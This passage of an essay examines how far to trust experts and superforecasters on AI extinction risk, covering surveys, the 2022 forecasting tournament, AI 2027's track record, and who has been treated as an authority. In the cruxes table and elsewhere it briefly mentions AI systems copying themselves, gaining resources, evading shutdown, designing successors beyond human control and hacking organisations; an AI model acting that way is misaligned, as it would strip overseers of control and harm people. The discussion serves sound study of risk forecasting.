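People in the same profession also disagree on the details. In 2024 Euan McLean published *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 people in the field. Most expected the first human-level AI to be a larger language model with some additions, but a minority thought it would take bigger breakthroughs. Many feared an AI takeover. When asked what their movement had got wrong, some said it had relied too much on theoretical arguments and had been too insular. Both criticisms are relevant to how much extra weight their estimates deserve, because people in a small community who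 read the same arguments may repeat one another's numbers.

As in Field's survey, the higher estimates could come from knowledge of the arguments or from self-selection. The Harvard study that quoted the 2023 mean suggests how strong self-selection can be. Before a public event on AI risk at the university, the audience gave extinction or severe disempowerment a mean probability of 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers. These people had chosen to attend but had not spent years on safety research. A small change in the question and the two years of AI progress between the surveys could also explain part of the difference.

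Public statements by laboratory staff have the same limitation. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews are not a representative poll of laboratory staff.

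### Subfield, seniority and country

Researchers' views differ clearly by subfield. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people at the conferences on general AI gave existential catastrophe a mean probability of 24%, three times the figure for the most cited AI authors. They also expected human-level AI ten years earlier. As with safety researchers, self-selection probably explains some of the difference.

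The 2016 AI Impacts survey found no clear link between a researcher's forecast date and either their career stage or their citation count. If experience made people better at forecasting AI, senior researchers' forecasts should have moved towards a common date. The survey can't show who was right, but it gives no reason to prefer the forecasts of senior or highly cited researchers to those of junior ones.

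The results for gender are mixed. Grace found in 2023 that women expected less extreme outcomes than men, whether good or bad. Among the language-technology researchers, however, 46% of women thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, compared with 36% of the whole group. The surveys may differ because they asked different questions, since a person can think a disaster is plausible without considering it likely.

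Country had the largest effect on predicted dates. In 2016, researchers from Asia gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, and those from North America within 74. The 2023 survey classified people by where they had studied as undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia again expected it sooner, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was higher. That median was at least 5% among researchers who had studied in the United States, those who had studied in Europe, those in industry and those in universities.

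Differences in technical knowledge seem unlikely to explain a gap of 44 years. These researchers publish at the same conferences and read the same papers, and the technical facts are the same in Beijing and Boston. The cause might be culture, local news or how people interpret the question, but whatever it is, it influences the forecasts more than any aspect of expertise the surveys have measured.

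## Do skilled forecasters judge the risk better than subject experts?

If AI researchers' forecasts still disagree despite their expertise, one alternative is to ask superforecasters, whatever they know about AI. These are people picked for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. They think an AI catastrophe is much less likely than AI specialists do, and months of paid argument have barely narrowed the gap.

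### How people become superforecasters

Most superforecasters qualified in tournaments that Tetlock and his colleagues ran from 2011 to 2015 with money from an American intelligence research agency. Each year the most accurate 2% of the volunteers received the title. Others earned it later for their accuracy on a public forecasting website, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

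Forecasters in the tournaments lost points equal to the square of their error. Someone who gave an event an 80% chance lost 0.2² = 0.04 points if it happened and 0.8² = 0.64 if it didn't. Superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, rather than having one lucky year, so skill must explain much of their success.

It is harder to say whether that skill extends to events without precedent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the average question in one such competition stayed open for 214 days, and that most evidence on this kind of forecasting covers periods of up to two years. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to test. If a type of disaster has a 3% chance of happening in each case, we would need about 100 independent cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster. This makes it hard to use a tournament to distinguish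 a forecaster who rightly says 3% from one who wrongly says 0.4%.

Superforecasters have some advantages. They are used to questions that span several fields, they usually begin by asking how often similar things have happened, and their careers don't depend on AI being important.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, apparently 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or existential risk in general. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.)

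Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments. It could also reward accuracy directly on questions about the next few years. Outcomes as distant as 2100 would be known too late for that, so for those questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say.

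A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The table gives the median estimates of the risk from AI.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
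| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about 8 times for 2100, so part of the disagreement is about timing. The full group of 80 experts, which included general risk specialists, gave a median 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 1%.

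The institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the different risks. Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave AI the largest share, as did the experts.

Forecasters with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of the risk, which would favour the superforecasters if the scores measure good judgement. But superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The scores may therefore partly measure how well people know their own group.

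Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong. That may be right, but people who sincerely expect an intelligence explosion would produce the same pattern, because they would predict a fairly normal few years followed by a drastic change.

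The tournament also had only about 30 AI experts, and they may not have been typical. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement, and about 42% of the experts had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### Looking for the questions that divide them

The superforecasters may not have understood the argument. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had hardly met it before, and that a few months was too little time to discuss it alongside a dozen other topics. The institute tested this idea with a smaller group in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with eleven people who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved the concerned participants. The median sceptic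 spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of governments' growing interest, rather than anything a sceptic had told them. These results are fairly good evidence that the sceptics weren't just ignorant of the case for concern, though the institute had chosen both groups because they disagreed strongly.

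The participants then looked for cruxes, events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. They and the institute came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the best of them. The table lists five of the events, with median estimates of how likely each one is and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did or didn't happen.

| Event by 2030 | Probability (concerned; sceptics) | Concerned group's estimate if yes; if no | Sceptics' estimate if yes; if no |
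|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes and deploys AI by itself | 10%; 2% | 30%; 21% | 0.21%; 0.10% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%; 1% | 25%; 23% | 1%; 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%; 3% | 6%; 32% | 0.10%; 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction through AI at least 5% | 30%; 5% | 28%; 17% | 1%; 0.02% |
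| 40% of a panel from other sciences accepts instrumental convergence | 50%; 30% | 21%; 21% | 0.13%; 0.11% |

The forecasts were rough, because participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and the researchers calculated the "if no" figures instead of asking for them. In the first row, the median sceptic would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 1 in 500 even if AI began to build AI without help. Most of the sceptics' doubt is therefore about the steps from automated AI research to catastrophe. Both groups' probabilities for AI building AI without help also look low in 2026, when AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories, although people still direct the work.

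The finding about copying and shutdown was among the best cruxes, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This is partly because someone who now gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also expect, with more than 10% probability, to learn something that will raise the estimate to 1%. If they did, their estimate would have to be above 0.1% already.

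Each group would learn most if people like themselves changed their minds. The concerned group would also change its estimates if superforecasters became worried, but the median sceptic would not respond at all if AI safety researchers became less worried. Neither group would change its estimates much if a hypothetical panel of evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, anthropologists and complex-systems researchers endorsed instrumental convergence. The participants evidently didn't think knowledge of those fields gave the panel authority on this question, though they may have been wrong to discount it.

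The two groups' forecasts on other questions were much closer than their headline figures. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

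But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected centuries to pass between AI outperforming people at most mental work and AI controlling events, whereas an intelligence explosion would leave little time between the two. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

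### Who was closer on AI progress?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

| Measure | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
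| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, but the superforecasters were further off every time. AI won an Olympiad gold medal in July 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters had expected this to happen in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030.

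The four results aren't independent, because the same advances in language models led to all of them. If we count them as a single surprise, they are only two to four times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely. The smaller factor still favours the experts, but a single surprise is weak evidence about whose forecasts to believe for the next 75 years.

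Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The climate questions suggest that some of the experts' success on AI may come from optimism about technology in general, not from knowledge of AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, the experts by more. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow.

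### The panel of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and 60 superforecasters. Its members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, much longer than most questionnaires take.

Experts and superforecasters no longer differ much on when general AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined general AI as a system better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both groups expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier. These experts include many economists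 and policy researchers, so the change since 2022 may partly reflect who is on the panel.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about AI research to test the idea that AI could speed up its own development. It concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel therefore seems to be repeating the mistake of the 2022 forecasts, even though its members knew, or could easily have found out, how those had turned out. The median also doesn't show the experts who expected fast progress and were right.

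*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* describes a problem with another of the panel's questions. Members predicted what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. But someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose slow progress gives the same answer as someone who is 51% sure. The criticism is correct, though it doesn't affect the questions that ask for dates or benchmark scores.

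Superforecasters and subject experts are closer on harm from AI than they were in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 both groups thought AI was more likely than not to cause a major harmful event by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction, so the superforecasters of 2022 could have agreed with this forecast without changing their minds about extinction.

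### How AI 2027 has done

Some specialists made the opposite error. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of that year. Several of the authors thought events would probably move more slowly.

In early 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the things they could measure had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they judged that most of their predictions without numbers were on pace. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until roughly March 2028. An outside judge might have graded the vaguer predictions more harshly, but the authors deserve credit for publishing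 a result that counts against them.

The forecasters behind the scenario have also changed their own predictions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their predicted dates for general AI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had become slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident.

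*AI 2027* predicted that AI would progress about one and a half times as fast in 2025 as it did. That error is much smaller than the tournament participants' error of putting the Olympiad gold medal ten years too late. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because they were forecasting years ahead and *AI 2027* only months ahead. The grading also doesn't test the scenario's central claim, because the intelligence explosion it describes was not due until 2027.

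### From benchmarks to catastrophe

When the institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero. This counts against the argument that people who were right about benchmarks are right about catastrophe too, and equally against the argument that superforecasters must be right about extinction because they were right about elections. The test is limited, however, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI.

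In a survey after the tournament, people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that general AI had arrived by 2070. Their answers give a better idea of how much the superforecasters' error about progress should matter.

| Group | Original estimate | If general AI arrives by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The original estimates differ from those in the first table because only some participants answered. If fast progress convinced superforecasters that general AI was certain by 2070, by their own reasoning they should raise their estimate to about 1%. That is more than four times their original estimate but only a sixth of the experts' figure. The rest of the gap concerns what happens after general AI arrives, including whether it would pursue harmful aims, whether people could stop it, and how hard it is to kill everyone.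 A score on a mathematics test provides little evidence on these questions.

### Should we ignore superforecasters on AI?

Larsen, one of the *AI 2027* authors, argues that superforecasters' views on AI risk should have basically no effect on anyone else's. He accepts four reasons for deferring to people:

- they have a good record on the exact subject;
- they belong to a field, such as mathematics, that selects strongly for being right because others can check the work;
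- they regularly give arguments that hold up when you examine them;
- they are honest and much more intelligent than you are.

Larsen thinks superforecasters fail on all four. He says they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and are selected much less rigorously than mathematicians. Those he has met were sensible but knew little about AI, and they relied on arguments such as how rarely new technology has caused extinction. He thinks AI is better compared to the arrival of a more intelligent species than to another technology. Someone who had worked at the forecasting site Metaculus agreed, reporting that many skilled forecasters hardly knew the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in learning them.

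That can't be true of the nine superforecasters in the 2023 project, who spent weeks on those arguments and could explain them. Not all skilled forecasters think the risk is low, either. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, gave much higher estimates than the tournament's superforecasters did. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's members had more technical knowledge than the superforecasters and had thought about AI for longer.

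The best reply to Larsen came from a commenter who agreed with some of his criticisms. The commenter argued that the risk depends on technology, regulation and how quickly people adopt AI, and that nobody has a proven record on all three. If nobody can check judgements about catastrophe, specialists as well as superforecasters have less reason to be confident. Specialists also talk mostly to one another, so an outside opinion can be useful even if it is often wrong. The commenter accepted that the benchmark results are a reason to give more weight to specialists who did better, but asked how much more.

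Larsen's preferred comparison with a new species also assumes part of what the two sides dispute. He admits that he is using his own views to judge the superforecasters' arguments, but denies that this is circular, because everyone has to judge arguments using their own views. He is right, but the sceptics can say the same when they reject his comparison, so this defence gives a third person no reason to side with him.

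His case is strong on the speed of AI progress, where specialists have done better and superforecasters have been wrong in the same direction several times. It is much weaker on how governments would respond to a dangerous AI system, or whether rival countries would agree to restrain one. Those questions resemble the political questions on which superforecasters earned their record, and building AI models gives little practice in answering them.

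## Who has been treated as an authority, and why?

Larsen would defer to people with a good track record on the exact subject, or to members of a field in which others can check the work. Nobody met either standard on self-improving AI, but governments and journalists still had to decide whom to ask. In 2009 the people best placed to be heard were established AI researchers, who mostly doubted the danger. By 2026 they were prize-winning scientists and the staff of AI companies, many of whom were worried.

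### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, the professional association of AI researchers, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI lists 25 panel members, 19 of whom met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Almost all were computer scientists, and none were from MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom had founded at Oxford.

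In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But the interim report records no vote and gives hardly any argument for the scepticism. The closest it comes to one is a remark that AI had progressed gracefully and that researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. Slow progress was a fair reason not to expect an explosion soon, but it was little evidence of what would happen once AI could do AI research.

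The panel was also less dismissive than its headline finding suggests. Members agreed that more research on checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could do technical work to estimate how likely one was.

Sociologists call the way people draw lines between experts and outsiders "boundary work". Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983 to describe how scientists present their work as different from religion, engineering or quackery, often to protect their authority or funding. Horvitz and Selman's report draws such a line when it attributes radical views to "futurists and science-fiction authors" and contrasts the concern of "non-experts" with the comfort of scientists. The line didn't fit the history very well, since AAAI's own description of the panel traces the idea to Good, a statistician,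 and to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician as well as a novelist.

Boundary work, or deciding who counts as an expert, can be justified. Astronomers who exclude astrologers can cite astrologers' failed predictions, but the panel had no comparable test for forecasts of an intelligence explosion. People on the other side did boundary work too. For example, one LessWrong reader discounted Hayes's views because he worked on narrow AI.

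Some people later changed where they drew the line between serious and fringe views. The astronomer Martin Rees had placed Vinge and Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe", as Burden recounts, and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. He later co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge. AAAI invited Bostrom to speak at its 2016 conference in Phoenix. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a later AAAI report in which general AI is one of 17 topics.

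### The independent institutes

While most AI researchers worked on other things, a few people outside the mainstream developed the case for concern. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI, and in 2005 Bostrom founded FHI. Both organisations were still tiny in the mid-2010s. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that MIRI raised about $1.2 million in 2014 and that FHI had a budget of about $1 million.

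Some people have been treated as authorities on the risk from self-improving AI because they had thought about it for longer than anyone else. As a result, they knew the arguments well, but without feedback they couldn't find out whether their judgement had improved.

Outside criticism might have made up for some of the missing feedback, but there was little of it. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher there, says that very little had been written on existential accidents apart from Bostrom's book and essays and Yudkowsky's essays. Very few sceptical experts had fully engaged with this writing. This may help explain why the mistake about completeness that Thornley described survived for so long.

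### Why computer scientists stayed away

Holden Karnofsky first heard the case for concern about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He later led Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became one of the largest funders of work on AI risk and is now called Coefficient Giving. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he explains that he felt unqualified to judge the argument, so he looked at who endorsed it and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He assumed that the experts had a strong counterargument but weren't bothering to state it. His best guess at that counterargument, published in 2012, was that advanced AI would work like a tool rather than an agent with goals.

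Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk from AI, or afraid of seeming unserious if they discussed it, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, but it attracted a lot of praise, and friends told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. He saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. A conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that no hidden counterargument existed.

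In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) concluded that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk. In his view, the problem mixed technical and social questions, did not bear directly on any recognisable near-term problem, and did not belong to any particular branch of computer science.

Much of this evidence is what friends in one city said about their colleagues. But in 2014 GiveWell also spoke to senior computer scientists, including Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, who had both served on the AAAI panel. GiveWell found the arguments against preparing for the risk largely unconvincing. Together, these reports make it fairly likely that many computer scientists had never examined the case for concern, so their silence was only weak evidence against that case and no evidence for it.

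Karnofsky also decided to give more weight to arguments that attracted attention in the effective altruism community. This meant that his foundation's choices would depend partly on the opinions of people it might fund.

### Four public statements

| Date | Some of the signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Russell, Bostrom, Rees | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
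| March 2023 | Bengio, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
| July 2026 | Over 1,100 employees of AI companies | American support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development |

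At least seven of the 25 members of the AAAI panel, including both chairs, signed the 2015 letter. Their signatures don't show that they had changed their minds, because the letter was broad enough for LeCun to sign too. GiveWell wasn't sure how many signatories thought loss of control was worth researching. It reasoned that if they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously, and if they didn't, they had failed to engage with the question, which was also a reason for concern. The two answers can't both make the danger more probable, as one of Kruel's readers had pointed out about a similar argument. The second could still be a reason to fund research, because a funder can do more about a neglected problem.

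In 2023 prize-winners and company heads made the warnings much more prominent. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* introduces Bengio as a Turing Award winner. TIME observes that the most powerful people at AI companies did not sign the pause letter. Three AI company chief executives signed the extinction statement two months later. The statement's organisers published only the names of people above a certain standing because they thought this would give it more authority.

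The extinction statement is a single sentence that compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability and doesn't mention self-improvement, so people who disagreed about most steps in the argument could sign it. The signatures showed that worry about extinction was no longer confined to outsiders, but not which arguments had persuaded the signatories. Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize in physics made him even more famous but didn't add to his knowledge of how to control AI.

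### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter of July 2026 rests on a different claim, that its signatories build the systems. They ask the US government to back international work on the technical methods and forms of governance needed to control the speed of automated AI development. They don't ask any company to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter specifically mentions the risk that AI systems will design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

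A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The first people listed are chief scientists and company founders, but the list also includes recruiters, a content producer and an account executive. The recruiters and others in non-technical jobs may have heard a lot about AI at work, but they have no special knowledge of whether it could improve itself beyond human control. Rohin Shah, who argued that coherence theorems don't show that AI will pursue goals, also signed, so a person can reject a well-known argument for the risk and still want a way to slow AI development.

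The list doesn't show how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign. Google is much larger than Anthropic but had only about a third as many signatories, which suggests that a company's culture, or the way the letter circulated, affected who signed. The signatories were not defying their employers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company helped to shape the wording. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an OpenAI statement endorsing the letter's aim. Even so, almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous.

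The letter influenced at least one politician. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, quotes him citing "serious warnings from the people building them" and recent incidents in which AI models hacked real organisations. The incidents are better evidence than the signatures, because outsiders can investigate what happened. Horvitz's position has also changed since 2009, as his co-authorship of the September 2026 paper shows.

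### How governments choose experts

After a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked Bengio to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the report's content.

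Most of Bengio's senior advisers were computer scientists, including Hinton, Russell and Dietterich. The advisers also included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, the political scientist Helen Margetts and the safety engineer John McDermid. Narayanan, who calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth, was also an adviser, so Bengio, as chair, did not pick only people who shared his concerns.

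The United Nations used an open competition to choose the members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The secretary-general proposed 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The rules call for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and allow no more than two members from one country or institution. Besides computer scientists, the panel includes the journalist Maria Ressa, who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

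These procedures make it harder to dismiss the experts as a clique, and a mixture of disciplines suits a question that spans several. But to distribute seats fairly, the rules allow each country only two members. This limits how many members can have experience of building the most advanced systems, because most people with that experience work in the United States or China. Bengio also sits on the UN panel, so if the two bodies agree, their agreement will not be fully independent.

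### Does shared funding shape opinion?

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the AI safety community's epistemic culture, meaning the habits and institutions through which it produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They examined online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and combine moral convictions with claims to knowledge. For example, a student might read an argument about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from a sympathetic charity, win an essay prize, and then publish research that the next student reads on the same forum.

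Funding is also concentrated. The interviewer on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its biggest supporter and that Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic. Her brother Dario, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of Open Philanthropy's two main advisers on AI risk in 2015. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a critical essay, points out that Open Philanthropy gave money to MIRI, FHI and two other safety organisations, and made a larger grant to OpenAI that came with a board seat for Karnofsky.

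Critics conclude that agreement within this community deserves little weight. Garfinkel offers some support for this in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. He thought that average views in the community had become less gloomy over three years and that new evidence could not fully explain the change, though he admitted that his memory might exaggerate it. Opinion that moves without new evidence is a sign of social influence, though in this case it moved away from alarm.

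Worry about AI came before most of the money, so the money didn't create it. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published their main arguments before Open Philanthropy existed, and Karnofsky spent years as a critic before he became a funder. Hinton and Bengio had already made their careers elsewhere when they began to warn about AI, though Open Philanthropy later helped to fund Bengio's LawZero. Money could still have determined which worried people got jobs and whose papers others read. Ahmed and colleagues' study of how ideas spread doesn't show that these ideas are false, because true ideas can spread through friends and grants as easily as false ones.

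People make a similar charge against the sceptics. The AAAI panel spoke for a field whose reputation and funding could suffer if the public became frightened. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta, which profits from AI and would bear the cost of strict rules. Andrew Ng, who was on the AAAI panel, said in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction to get regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. But Ng invests in AI companies, so he also has a financial interest.

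Like the worried, the sceptics can point out that many of them held their views before they had anything to gain. Their critics also have to explain why people with similar interests disagree. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the warnings, while Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist in 2026, signed "Pacing the Frontier". Funding and employment probably influence which questions people study and how forcefully they speak, but they are poor predictors of whether a particular scientist will be worried.

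### Whom do people defer to?

Sam Clarke asked readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whose opinions they relied on to judge when advanced AI will arrive. In October 2022, 91 people named up to three sources each. The most common answers were their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher who had estimated the computing power needed for AI that would transform the economy. Each was named at least twice as often as any other answer. The next most common were Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the safety researcher Paul Christiano.

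None of these five people held a university post, and all were prominent in the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Anyone could answer the survey, so it can't show how common these choices were, even on the two forums. It also didn't measure how much people deferred. Someone who named Cotra may have read her long report closely and found it convincing.

Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano as an Open Philanthropy cluster because their assumptions overlapped. A reader who consulted all three would have had fewer than three independent opinions. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date from about 2050 to about 2040. If 20 people had copied her date, a poll would have shown 21 changed forecasts, all resulting from her revision.

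## How can an outsider weigh experts who disagree?

Clarke's respondents had to decide whom to trust on AI, and so does a minister who can't follow a dispute about neural networks. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), considered a listener in this position. Two experts contradict each other, and the listener has to choose between them without time to become an expert too. Goldman, a philosopher, lists five kinds of evidence that could help:

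- the arguments the experts give;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by other experts, including degrees and prizes;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

### How far the evidence goes

Outsiders usually can't check an expert's premises, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman treats this as an indirect sign of expertise, but warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice at debating. Around 2015 this test favoured people who worried about AI, because Karnofsky had found that few critics had engaged with their case. The test is less useful now that philosophers such as Thornley and Gallow have examined particular arguments in detail and sceptics have shown that they can summarise the case for concern.

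Prizes help even less. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award and still disagree about the risk, and there is no degree or prize for judging whether people could control a superhuman system.

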